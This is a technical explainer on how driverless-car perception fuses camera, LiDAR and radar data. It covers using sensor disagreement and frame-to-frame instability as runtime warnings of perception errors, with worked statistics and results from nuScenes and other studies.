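# Sensor disagreement and instability over time as warnings of unreliable machine perception

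## How multi-sensor perception works and why its errors can go unnoticed

Machine perception is the part of a robot or self-driving car that turns raw sensor readings into a description of what is around it, where each object is and how fast it is moving. A planner then uses that description to choose a path. Most driverless cars combine several modalities, or kinds of sensor data, such as camera images and laser measurements, into one estimate of the scene. This step is called fusion. Neural networks do most of the interpreting, and they do it well, but they sometimes make errors that leave no sign in their output.

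This has led to interest in monitors, components that run alongside the perception system and estimate whether its current output is reliable. On the road, a monitor has no ground truth to compare against, so it has to rely on indirect signs of error. One possible sign is cross-modal disagreement, a measured conflict between what two modalities imply about the same place and moment. Another is temporal instability, change from frame to frame beyond what motion in the scene explains.

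### What each sensor measures

For example, a car might be travelling at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk while a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, standing beside a parked van, is about to cross. In this example, the car has the sensors described in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019): six cameras, five radars and one spinning LiDAR, a device that times the echoes of laser pulses. The nuScenes dataset holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and much of the research on monitors uses it. Commercial vehicles carry more sensors. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars on its sixth-generation system, and Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operations with that system.

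The front camera records colour, edges and texture. Its image is 1,600 pixels wide and covers 70 degrees, so the pedestrian appears roughly 65 pixels tall, which is easily enough to recognise a person. The camera's weak point is distance, because a single image does not show whether a figure is small and near or large and far away. The network has to infer depth from learned cues, and *SARFusion* (2026) identifies distant, occluded and weakly textured objects as the hard cases. Darkness, glare, fog and rain also degrade the image.

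LiDAR measures distance directly, to within about 2 centimetres on this car, but its measurements are sparse. Its 32 beams spread over 40 degrees vertically, so neighbouring beams are nearly 70 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and two or three of them hit a standing adult. At 60 metres, one or two do. LiDAR works well at night but records no colour. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) rates its performance in heavy rain, fog or snow as poor, the same rating it gives the camera.

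Radar gets their best grade for bad weather. It also reaches farther (250 metres here, against 70 for the LiDAR) and measures speed to about 0.1 km/h from the Doppler shift of the returning wave. It measures only the speed along the line of sight, so a pedestrian walking straight across the car's path produces almost no shift. Radar also produces few returns and measures their direction imprecisely. In nuScenes, an object 50 metres away yields at most ten returns. Radar used to be the only one of the three sensors that measured speed directly, but some newer LiDARs, which modulate the frequency of their light, can do so too. *AevaScenes* (2026) reports that adding Doppler speed to single-frame detectors raised average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, by 27 to 37 points for moving vehicles 200 to 400 metres away with only five to ten laser points on them.

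### From measurements to tracked objects

A detector is a neural network that turns sensor data into a list of detections. Each detection has a box in space, a class such as "pedestrian", a confidence score and often a speed. Fusion can happen before, inside or after the detector, which affects what a monitor can compare.

Early fusion combines the sensors' data before detecting objects. In PointPainting, which *CLOCs-R* (2026) reviews, the software matches each LiDAR point to a pixel in the camera image, attaches that pixel's class scores to the point, and passes the "painted" points to an ordinary LiDAR detector. *MLF-4DRCNet* (2025) notes that such methods are highly sensitive to calibration, the record of the sensors' positions and angles relative to one another. An aiming error of one degree shifts the match by half a metre at the pedestrian's distance, enough to paint some of her points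 as part of a van.

Mid-level fusion gives each modality its own network and merges their internal features, the numbers a network computes between input and output. BEVFusion and many other systems merge them on a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of the ground seen from above. LiDAR features are easy to place on the grid because every LiDAR point has a position. Camera features first need a depth estimate, and where that estimate is off, the camera and LiDAR features of the same object end up in neighbouring cells. Weights learned in training determine how much each sensor counts in each cell. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) object in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* that nobody can audit those weights before deployment.

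Late fusion runs a complete detector for each modality and then reconciles their lists of detected objects. CLOCs, for example, pairs overlapping camera and LiDAR candidates, and a small network rescores each LiDAR candidate using the overlap, the two confidence scores and the distance. Because CLOCs only rescores and prunes, it cannot recover an object that the LiDAR detector never proposed. *RadarXFormer* (2026) argues more broadly that late fusion depends heavily on the accuracy of the individual detectors. Late fusion is useful for monitoring, though, because software can compare the two separate lists. A mid-level system produces only one list, so a monitor has to examine the features or run extra single-sensor detectors.

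The next step is tracking, which links detections of one object across frames into a record called a track. For every new frame, the tracker predicts where each tracked object should now be, matches the new detections to those predictions, and corrects each track's position and speed. A detection without a match may start a new track, and a track that goes several frames without a detection ends. If the detector misses the pedestrian for a single frame, the tracker continues her track by prediction, so the planner still has an estimate of where she is. The tracker can't do this if the detector has never found her, because she has no track.

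### How an error stays silent

The detector can leave a real object off the list (a missed object, or false negative), list one that does not exist (a false object), give the wrong class, or get the position or speed wrong. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes a finer scheme of six error types, with separate types for duplicates and for objects with both class and position wrong, for example.

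The type an error is assigned to depends partly on the scoring rules. Under the nuScenes rules, a detection matches a real object of the same class if their centres on the ground lie within a set distance, and the score averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A box 3 metres from the pedestrian is a hit at the 4-metre limit, but counts as both a missed object and a false detection at the other three. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that matching by centres is used to separate finding an object from measuring its exact size, which sparse LiDAR points often do not allow. The nuScenes rules also exclude labelled objects that returned neither a laser nor a radar echo, so the score does not count a failure to find something only the camera could have shown.

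Missed objects are difficult for a monitor because a detector can lose them at several steps. A camera detector starts with far more candidate boxes than there are objects. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Miller and colleagues count 1,000 in the network Faster R-CNN and 163,206 in RetinaNet. The network adjusts each box, scores it for every class, and drops boxes that score below a minimum (0.3 in their experiments). Where several remaining boxes overlap, it keeps the one with the highest score. The network can miss a pedestrian because no candidate box covers her, the adjustment moves the box off her, the classifier assigns her to another class or to the background, or a badly placed box with a higher score replaces a good one.

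On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the two networks missed 28.8 and 32.7 per cent of the objects. In most of those cases, the network had found a well-placed candidate, but the classifier treated it as background. The networks are old and the photographs are not street scenes, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many objects a current car would miss. The way the objects were missed is probably more relevant to current cars.

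Only the final list of detections reaches the planner. Confidence scores are attached to entries on that list, so a missed object has no low score to serve as a warning. The planner receives the same output for an empty stretch of road as for one with an undetected pedestrian. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, call this kind of failure silent. Earlier stages of the detector may still retain some trace of the object. Miller and colleagues found that when Faster R-CNN's classifier dismissed an object as background, the earlier proposal stage had reliably rated the region as likely to contain something. They suggest using that rating as an input to a warning system.

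Hardware diagnostics can miss perception errors because they look for problems such as dropped frames, memory errors or an overheating processor. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) point out that a network can run without any error in its code or processor and still return a wrong prediction because the input does not resemble the training data. The car industry has separate standards for the two problems. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design is not good enough for the situation. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) classify mistakes on familiar kinds of input, mistakes on unfamiliar kinds and deliberate manipulation as functional insufficiencies.

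### Inconsistency is not the same as error

If the machine's internal state doesn't show whether its perception is correct, facts about the physical world may help. Camera, LiDAR and radar observe the same street, so their outputs should agree once software has converted them to common coordinates. Solid objects move continuously, so estimates of them should change smoothly. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 12 centimetres between two camera frames. If the detection of that person jumps two metres sideways between frames, or flickers on and off, the cause is more likely an error in the perception system than anything the person did.

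Sensors can disagree, and their output can change abruptly, for ordinary reasons even when perception is working correctly. A truck 100 metres away is within the radar's range but beyond the LiDAR's, so only the radar should detect it. The sensors also don't sample at exactly the same instant. The LiDAR takes 50 milliseconds to complete a turn, and the car travels 0.7 metres in that time. Caesar and colleagues keep this mismatch small by triggering each camera as the laser sweeps past the centre of its view. Abrupt changes can also be correct. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, they appear suddenly, and the output should change just as suddenly.

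So each signal measures inconsistency, while the thing one wants to know is whether the fused output is wrong. Four cases follow.

| | Fused output right | Fused output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Camera and LiDAR both place the pedestrian at 30 metres, and her track moves smoothly | Neither detector finds her, frame after frame |
| **Inconsistent** | Only the camera detector finds her, and fusion keeps her | Only the camera detector finds her, and fusion drops her |

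Sensors often disagree even when the system's answer is right. In a sense, that is why a system has several, since there would be little reason to use more than one if they never differed. A monitor that raises an alarm at every disagreement therefore often flags fusion that is working as intended. The case where the sensors are consistent and wrong is worse, because neither warning signal appears. Cao and colleagues meet the same ambiguity when they map where each sensor is reliable. They subtract the LiDAR detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds, from the camera detector's. The result is zero both where the two detectors find everything and where they find nothing, so they use another measure, the share of objects that at least one detector finds, to tell these cases apart.

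### Scoring a monitor

Once someone has labelled the frames of a test drive, we can count how many fall into each of the four cases. This invented example assumes that perception failed in 100 of 1,000 frames and that the monitor behaved as follows.

| | Perception failed | Perception sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| **No alarm** | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

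The monitor's recall is the share of real failures it flags, 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent. Its false alarm rate is the share of failure-free frames it flags, 90 out of 900, or 10 per cent. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are justified, 60 out of 150, or 40 per cent. Accuracy is a poor guide here because this monitor is right in 870 of the 1,000 frames, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 900.

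Precision depends on how rare failures are, which recall and false alarm rate do not account for. If both rates stay the same but perception fails in only 10 of the 1,000 frames, the monitor raises 6 justified alarms and 99 false ones, and its precision drops to about 6 per cent.

Most monitors output a score, and an engineer picks the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases recall, the share of failures caught, but also causes more false alarms. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure. For example, if three failures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two non-failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A monitor with a decent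 AUROC can still be unusable, since a safety case may require 95 per cent recall and the monitor may raise too many false alarms at that setting. Some papers therefore report that false alarm rate separately.

All these figures also depend on what counted as a failure. Yatbaz and colleagues count a frame as failed if the detector misses even one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, which happened in 15 per cent of their test frames. Other researchers instead test whether a monitor detects unfamiliar input. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, argue against that practice because unfamiliar input can be safe and familiar input can be dangerous. They add that some errors matter less than others. For example, mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not affect how the car drives.

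### Other kinds of monitor

Checks for sensor disagreement and instability over time compete with several older methods of detecting perception errors. The one that needs the least computation uses the detector's own confidence scores. Ferreira and colleagues distrust these scores because networks return wrong answers with high confidence, and in tests by Yatbaz and colleagues the scores did worse than chance at flagging missed objects. Novelty detectors compare the current input, or the internal features it produces, with what occurred in training. One design that Schotschneider and colleagues describe stores the range of values each internal unit took during training and raises a flag when a value falls outside that range. Learned error predictors are extra networks trained on the detector's past successes and failures, so they need labelled failures.

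Schotschneider and colleagues sort monitoring methods by whether they observe inputs, internal features or outputs, and conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) attributes part of this patchy coverage to research communities working separately. Sensor disagreement and instability over time span several categories. Ferreira and colleagues classify checks for flickering detections as output monitoring and put comparison with another sensor in a separate category, while a sudden jump in a network's features would belong with the internal monitors.

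Comparison with a second sensor has one clear advantage over novelty detection because its reference is a fresh observation of the same street rather than a summary of old data. But according to Ferreira and colleagues, it is useful mainly for questions of geometry. A LiDAR can be used to check a camera's estimate of where a traffic light hangs, but not whether the light is red.

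## Comparing what two sensors report about the same object

Suppose a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each report a car about 50 metres ahead. To check whether the two reports conflict, software first has to align them in time, convert them to the same coordinate frame, and match the camera detections to the LiDAR detections. It then measures the difference and compares it with a threshold. A mistake at any of these steps can create a disagreement even though both detectors are right.

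### Bringing the measurements to one time and place

The sensors run at different rates, so the software first pairs their measurements by timestamp. The system in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) considers pairing two detections only if their timestamps differ by less than a set maximum. A short maximum leaves some detections unpaired, while a long one allows pairs in which the object moved between the two measurements. If the object already has a track, the software can use the object's estimated speed to predict where it was at the other sensor's timestamp. This only works if the sensors' clocks agree, and Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list timing mismatches between sensors among the causes of faulty data.

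The vehicle's own movement needs a separate correction. Wheel-speed and inertial sensors measure how far the vehicle moved and turned between the two timestamps, and the software adjusts the older measurement to match. Without this correction, turning causes larger errors for more distant objects. A car that turns at 20 degrees per second, as it might at a junction, rotates by one degree in 50 milliseconds, which makes an object 50 metres away appear to shift sideways by almost 0.9 metres.

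To compare a LiDAR detection with a camera image, the software converts the detection's LiDAR coordinates into camera coordinates, then into pixels. In the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f × X / Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. For the nuScenes front camera, f is about 1,266.

The accuracy of the conversion depends on the calibration. If the calibration record is wrong by one degree, the sideways shift at 50 metres is 50 × tan(1°), or 0.87 metres, which is about 22 pixels in the image. A pedestrian half a metre wide is only 13 pixels wide at this distance, so the LiDAR and camera boxes would not overlap at all. For a car 1.8 metres wide, two otherwise identical boxes would still share about a third of the area they cover together. An error in a sensor's recorded position, by contrast, shifts the projection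 more at close range. An error of five centimetres shifts it by 21 pixels at 3 metres but by only about one pixel at 50 metres.

*Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets* (2025) describes installation errors of one to a few degrees as common. Calibration should remove them, but Possenti and colleagues point out that vibration and heat can move the sensors later. Small errors are also hard to detect automatically. *FlowCalib* (2026) describes a network that uses the apparent motion of the scene to judge whether a LiDAR has rotated relative to the vehicle. The network was right in 90 per cent of cases for errors between 2 and 5 degrees, but in only 74 per cent for errors between 0.5 and 2 degrees.

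Good calibration figures can also mislead. *Agreement Is Not Accuracy* (2026) lists calibration methods with reported differences of 2 to 10 millimetres, but these figures often measure how well two results match. The paper instead uses physical reference points on six LiDAR units and investigates systematic errors in the LiDARs' beam angles, which can go undetected in the calibration between LiDAR and camera.

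Bad calibration can make two sensors appear to disagree about an object that both detected. The disagreement is then a false alarm about the object, but it may still be a useful warning of a problem with the vehicle, because fusion relies on the same calibration. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) repeated, with a real vehicle, simulated scenarios in which a rotated LiDAR had made the Apollo driving software violate safety rules. On average, 82 per cent of the violations occurred again.

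### Deciding which detections belong together

Once both sets of detections are in one frame, the software needs to measure how closely they match. One option is overlap, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Overlap works well for large, well-measured boxes, but *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) calls it unstable when few laser points hit an object. The distance between centres is less sensitive to small errors when objects are small, but it can mislead for long ones. If the laser hits only the rear of a 12-metre lorry, the centre of those points is about 6 metres from the lorry's real centre.

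The software must also give each detection at most one partner. *CLIFE* (2026), a roadside system for detecting pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, projects LiDAR detections into the camera image and searches for camera detections within a set radius. It then matches greedily, pairing the closest two detections first, then the closest two among those left.

Greedy matching is fast, but a small shift can make it leave detections unmatched. For example, a camera detector might place two pedestrians at 0 and 1.0 metres along a line, while a calibration error moves both LiDAR detections by 0.6 metres, to 0.6 and 1.6. Greedy matching first pairs the camera detection at 1.0 with the LiDAR detection at 0.6 because they are closest, although they belong to different people. The remaining two detections are 1.6 metres apart. If the limit is 1 metre, they stay unmatched, and the monitor registers two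 objects, each found by only one sensor. An algorithm that minimises the total distance would choose the correct pairs, whose distances add up to 1.2 metres instead of 2.0.

Using class as a condition for matching has a similar side effect. *CLIFE* matches pedestrians and cyclists separately from vehicles, which prevents a pedestrian from being paired with the van beside her. But if one detector labels a cyclist as a vehicle, the matching produces two unmatched objects instead of one object with a disputed class. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) first matches radar and camera detections using learned features, then matches the rest by distance.

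### How large a difference counts as a conflict

For a matched pair, the simplest comparison is to subtract one distance from the other. A gap of 2 metres would be ordinary for a camera's depth estimate but very large for radar, so the software divides the gap by its expected spread. If the two estimates are d1 and d2, and their errors have standard deviations s1 and s2, the normalised residual is

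r = (d1 − d2) / √(s1² + s2²)

If the errors are independent, average zero and follow a normal distribution, then r² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. When both sensors are working properly, r² exceeds 3.84 in 5 per cent of cases and 6.63 in 1 per cent, so these values can serve as thresholds. For a position on the ground, which has two coordinates, the 5 per cent threshold is 5.99.

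For example, a camera network might estimate that a car is 40 metres away, with a spread of 4 metres, while radar measures 32 metres, with a spread of 0.3 metres. The squared residual is 8² / (4² + 0.3²), or about 3.98. The monitor would flag this pair at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level. The 1 per cent level seems more sensible on a busy street because, with 20 matched objects per frame and independent errors, it would raise at least one false flag in 18 per cent of frames, compared with 64 per cent at the 5 per cent level.

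The example also shows that a noisy sensor is a poor check on a precise one. Nearly all of the expected spread comes from the camera, so if the radar were wrong by 3 metres, ten times its usual error, and the camera were exactly right, the squared residual would be only 0.56.

The comparison is reliable only if s1 and s2 are realistic, and neural networks often estimate their own uncertainty poorly. If the camera's true spread were 6 metres rather than the assumed 4, a monitor using the 5 per cent threshold would flag about 19 per cent of sound pairs.

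The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. If they have a correlation of ρ, the value under the square root becomes s1² + s2² − 2ρ·s1·s2. In the example above, a correlation of −0.5 would lower the squared residual to 3.70, just below the 5 per cent threshold, and a correlation of +0.5 would raise it to 4.30. The effect is larger when the sensors are equally precise. Two estimates that differ by 1 metre, each with a spread of 0.5 metres, have a squared residual of 2 if their errors are independent and 10 if the correlation is 0.8. A monitor that assumes independence when the correlation is positive therefore misses conflicts it should flag. Changing the denominator cannot reveal error that both estimates share, because subtracting one estimate from the other cancels it.

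A system's design can easily make the reports being compared correlated. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues describe depth networks that take radar as an additional input and learn from LiDAR measurements. Checking such a network's output against radar or LiDAR therefore partly compares a sensor with itself.

Zhou and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, a different residual that divides the gap by the sum of the two spreads. For the car in the example, this gives 8 / 4.3, or 1.86, compared with 1.99 under the usual formula. The sum corresponds to ρ = −1, where the errors always point in opposite directions. This correlation gives the largest possible denominator, so the residual raises fewer false flags but misses more real conflicts.

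### Comparing speed and occupied space

A monitor can also compare the speeds reported by radar and camera, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, once the software has extracted the line-of-sight part of the camera's estimate. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second, at 45 degrees to the line of sight, should produce a Doppler speed of about 3.5 metres per second. The camera's estimate is often the less accurate of the two. If its depth errors have a spread of 1 metre and are independent between frames, the speed calculated from two frames half a second apart has a spread of 2.8 metres per second. A longer track improves the estimate but delays the comparison.

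A system can also compare whether the sensors agree that a region of space is occupied, without matching objects. A laser beam that returns from a wall 40 metres away has crossed the space in front of the wall without being blocked. If the camera detector reports a pedestrian at 30 metres in the same direction, the LiDAR provides direct evidence that the spot is empty, which is stronger than a missing LiDAR detection. Conversely, a cluster of laser points above the road shows that something is there, even if no detector can classify it.

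*Perception Simplex* (2022) uses this second kind of evidence to catch obstacles that a neural network missed. A classical algorithm with no learned parts groups LiDAR points into obstacles, and the vehicle brakes if the network has missed one in a dangerous position. Developers can state in advance that the algorithm will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the LiDAR and the algorithm's settings. The minimum height rises with distance because the beams spread apart, which limits the speed at which the vehicle is guaranteed to stop in time.

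Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested an extended version of the LiDAR check in the CARLA driving simulator. They made the neural driving system ignore a parked obstacle in its lane. Without the LiDAR check, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With the check, it stopped without hitting the obstacle every time, which ended each run before the car finished the route. When the missed obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the original check could stop the car unnecessarily. The extended version, which also uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, only released the throttle and let the car drive on. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and assumes that the LiDAR works.

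### When only one sensor reports an object

An object that only one sensor reports is the hardest result to interpret. If only the camera detector reports a pedestrian, either it has produced a false detection or the LiDAR detector has missed a real person. The mismatch looks the same in both cases, and existing systems handle it in opposite ways. *LV-DOT* (2025), a system for small mobile robots, discards camera detections that have no LiDAR match within the range the two sensors share. *CLIFE* keeps them so that a person stays in the output when one sensor fails.

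Which policy is better depends mainly on how reliable the sensor that reported nothing is at that distance. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 camera detections are real, and that the LiDAR detector finds 80 per cent of the real objects and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the false ones. Discarding the 235 unmatched camera detections would then remove 190 real objects along with 45 false ones. If the LiDAR detector found 99 per cent of the real objects, as it might at close range, only about 10 of 55 unmatched detections would be real. Cao and colleagues therefore measure disagreement object by object and relate it to each object's attributes.

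The monitor has to check that a sensor could have detected an object before counting a missing detection as evidence. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) describes a method for networks of roadside sensors that includes this check. A sensor has no influence on the result if the object is outside its field of view or hidden behind something else. If the sensor had a clear view but didn't report the object, the method records a miss and treats it as evidence that the object does not exist.

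Dempster-Shafer theory is a way of combining evidence that lets each sensor assign part of its weight to "unknown". Suppose a camera assigns 0.8 to "exists" and 0.2 to "unknown". The method splits the unknown weight evenly between "exists" and "does not exist", so the estimated probability that the object exists is 0.9. If a van blocks the LiDAR's view, the LiDAR assigns all its weight to "unknown" and the probability stays at 0.9. If the LiDAR has a clear view but detects nothing, and the designers trust it at 0.6, the probability falls to about 0.69. Treating a blocked LiDAR as one that had a clear view and detected nothing would therefore make a real pedestrian look much more doubtful.

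The visibility check can be wrong because it relies on the position that the other sensors report. If the camera's depth estimate is 8 metres too short, a pedestrian behind a van may appear to be in front of it, and the check then wrongly counts a miss against the LiDAR. Calibration errors cause the same problem. When Geissler and colleagues rotated one of 12 simulated motorway radars by a few degrees, its share of misses rose significantly, because it no longer covered a part of the road that the software still treated as within its view.

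### Checks on real sensor data

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) describes a monitor that compares the complete lists of objects from a camera and a LiDAR. A research group at Clausthal University of Technology built the monitor, which was installed on a one-eighth-scale model car. It first removes all objects outside a safety zone, whose size depends on the car's speed and steering angle. It then compares the class, distance, width and height of the remaining objects. The permitted differences come from a hazard analysis. If any object is still unmatched when a time limit expires, the monitor reports an inconsistency.

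They tested the monitor in three scenes with a stationary car. It raised an alarm when only the LiDAR-based detector found a wooden dummy inside the safety zone, but not when the dummy was outside the zone. It also raised no alarm for a traffic light that both detectors found. These results confirm that the logic works, but three scenes are too few to estimate an error rate. Both detectors worked on flat images and took their distances from the same LiDAR camera, so an error in its range measurement would affect both, and the comparison would largely miss it. The monitor also treats two empty detection lists as consistent, so it raises no alarm if both detectors miss the same person.

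A later version runs on a Volkswagen ID.3. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, blocked its path with a box that had a poster of a car on it. The camera detector classified the poster as a truck, the LiDAR detector found no vehicle, and the ID.3 made an emergency stop when the box entered the safety zone. The design requires a majority of detectors to confirm each object, which with only two detectors means both. The monitor could therefore detect the conflict but not identify which detector was right. This was again a demonstration, with no count of false alarms in ordinary traffic.

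Other systems use one sensor to check a location that the other has already reported, so they don't have to match two lists. In *Cross-modal verification for 3D object detection*, Zhang, Rogozan and Bensrhair (2021) project every box from a LiDAR detector into the camera image, cut out that region and shrink it to 64 by 64 pixels. A small neural network then classifies the region as foreground (a car, pedestrian or cyclist) or background, and the system deletes the boxes classified as background.

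They tested this on KITTI, a German driving dataset, with three LiDAR detectors and three classes of object. The paper describes the reduction in false detections both as "up to 50%" and as more than half. Its detailed counts show a range from 24 to 66 per cent, and 49 per cent when added together. The results for pedestrians with the detector PointPillars show the trade-off:

| Pedestrian detections by PointPillars | Before the check | After the check |
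|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 1,126 | 1,071 |
| **False** | 6,555 | 2,252 |

The check removed 4,303 false detections but also deleted 55 correct ones, about 5 per cent of the pedestrians the detector had found. For a system that brakes for pedestrians, this may be too many. Average precision hardly changed, and Zhang and colleagues explain that most of the false detections had low confidence scores. A planner that ignored low-scoring detections would never have reacted to many of them, so the check would help it less than the count of 4,303 suggests. The check also can't find a pedestrian whom the LiDAR detector missed, because it only examines boxes that the detector proposed.

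Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, use an even simpler check on an instrumented golf cart. When the radar tracks an obstacle, the software projects the obstacle's position into the camera image and counts the edge pixels in that region, which are pixels where brightness changes sharply. If at least 2.5 per cent of the region's pixels are edge pixels, the camera check confirms the obstacle. Otherwise the cart does not brake for it.

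One of the researchers labelled 317 such regions by hand, and the check's AUROC on them was 0.898. At the chosen threshold, the check confirmed 158 of the 159 regions that contained an obstacle, but also 80 of the 158 that did not. Raising the threshold to 8 per cent reduced these false confirmations to 24, but the check then rejected 29 real obstacles. In the evening, when street lights and reflections add edges, only 27 per cent of the confirmed regions contained an obstacle.

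The cart braked in all 33 staged tests with a real threat, but also in all three tests where objects stood near its path and posed no threat. Although the AUROC was almost 0.9, the camera check let through half of the radar's false targets, because the threshold had to be low enough to keep the real ones. Akula and colleagues say the system's largest limitation is calibration between radar and camera. They add that small projection errors become more noticeable at short distances, as one would expect if a sensor's recorded position were wrong.

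## How often working sensors disagree, and how often they miss the same object

A mismatch between two detectors is a useful warning only if mismatches are uncommon when everything is working. Cao and colleagues counted how often mismatches occur in ordinary driving. They ran the camera-only detector StreamPETR and the LiDAR-only detector TransFusion-L on the 6,019 annotated frames of the nuScenes validation set, and sorted all 187,544 labelled objects by which detector had found them. An object counted as found if a detection with a confidence of at least 0.3 overlapped it sufficiently when seen from above.

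| Share of labelled objects (%) | Both | LiDAR only | Camera only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All objects** | 37.8 | 22.4 | 8.6 | 31.2 |
| Car | 52.1 | 19.6 | 5.3 | 23.0 |
| Truck | 46.5 | 24.2 | 2.9 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrian | 28.4 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 37.1 |
| Bicycle | 21.3 | 18.5 | 14.2 | 46.0 |
| Traffic cone | 30.2 | 14.3 | 16.8 | 38.7 |
| **0–10 m** | 70.9 | 13.5 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| **10–30 m** | 46.2 | 22.8 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
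| **30–50 m** | 30.2 | 26.9 | 7.7 | 35.2 |
| **Over 50 m** | 19.1 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 58.3 |

The detectors disagreed about 31.0 per cent of the objects, the sum of the two middle columns. The camera was most useful for small objects. It alone found 16.8 per cent of traffic cones but only 2.9 per cent of trucks. Objects that only the camera found were most common between 10 and 30 metres away. At that range, according to Cao and colleagues, laser returns are already sparse but the image is still sharp enough to show a small object.

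They conclude that an object's size, not its distance, determines which sensor detects it. That seems too strong, because LiDAR's lead in recall grows from 3 percentage points within 10 metres to 19 points between 30 and 50 metres. The lead also varies with direction, averaging 7 points in front of the car and 20 points behind it, probably because of the rear camera. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) gives that camera's focal length as 4 millimetres, against 5.5 for the front and side cameras, with the same image sensor. An object behind the car therefore appears about a quarter smaller than it would at the same distance in front.

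### What an alarm at every disagreement would catch

The validation frames contain 31 labelled objects on average, so a monitor that flagged every disagreement would raise about ten flags per frame. False detections would add more. (This figure and the other rates in this section that Cao and colleagues do not report are calculations from their table.)

On the road, the disagreement rate would look even higher, because objects that both detectors miss would not be counted. Of the objects that at least one detector found, 45 per cent were found by only one. This share rose from 25 per cent within 10 metres to 54 per cent beyond 50 metres.

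These flags would still leave many misses unnoticed. At least one detector missed 62.2 per cent of the objects, and in half of those cases both detectors missed the object, so there was no disagreement to expose the miss. The LiDAR detector found 42 per cent of the objects that the camera detector missed, but the camera detector found only 22 per cent of those that the LiDAR detector missed. A system that relies mainly on LiDAR would therefore get little warning of its misses from its camera.

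A better camera detector finds more of the pedestrians that the LiDAR detector misses. When Cao and colleagues compared three camera detectors with the same LiDAR detector, the share of pedestrians found only by the camera rose from 6.4 per cent with the weakest to 13.7 per cent with StreamPETR. The share of the LiDAR detector's missed pedestrians that the camera found therefore rose from about 13 to 27 per cent. The number of camera-only flags for pedestrians also doubled.

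Cao and colleagues did not record whether a fused detector found each object, so the 31.0 per cent is not an error rate for the fused output. The 31.2 per cent is not one either, because fusion might find an object from two weak signals that neither single-sensor detector accepted.

### Joint misses are more common than chance would predict

The camera detector missed 53.6 per cent of the objects and the LiDAR detector missed 39.8 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss 21.3 per cent of the objects (0.536 × 0.398). Both actually missed 31.2 per cent, or about 18,500 more objects than expected.

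Distance could explain the excess of shared misses. Both detectors get worse with range, so mixing near and far objects makes their misses look related even if they are independent at any given distance. If distance were the whole explanation, the excess would disappear within each distance band.

| Distance | Joint misses if independent (%) | Joint misses observed (%) | Share of LiDAR misses the camera exposes (%) |
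|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 2.9 | 5.2 | 67 |
| 10–30 m | 13.2 | 19.7 | 36 |
| 30–50 m | 26.6 | 35.2 | 18 |
| Over 50 m | 47.9 | 58.3 | 6 |

The excess remains in every band. The published percentages imply that roughly 8, 42, 29 and 21 per cent of the objects lie in the four bands. If misses were independent within each band, this mix would give a joint miss rate of about 24 per cent overall. Differences between the bands therefore explain only about a quarter of the excess.

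Occlusion probably explains some of the rest. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, studied which pedestrians three camera detectors and three LiDAR detectors missed in the same validation set. All six did worse when something partly hid the pedestrian. Other factors mainly affected one type of sensor. Camera detectors missed more pedestrians at greater distances, while LiDAR detectors were more likely to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying down than people who were moving.

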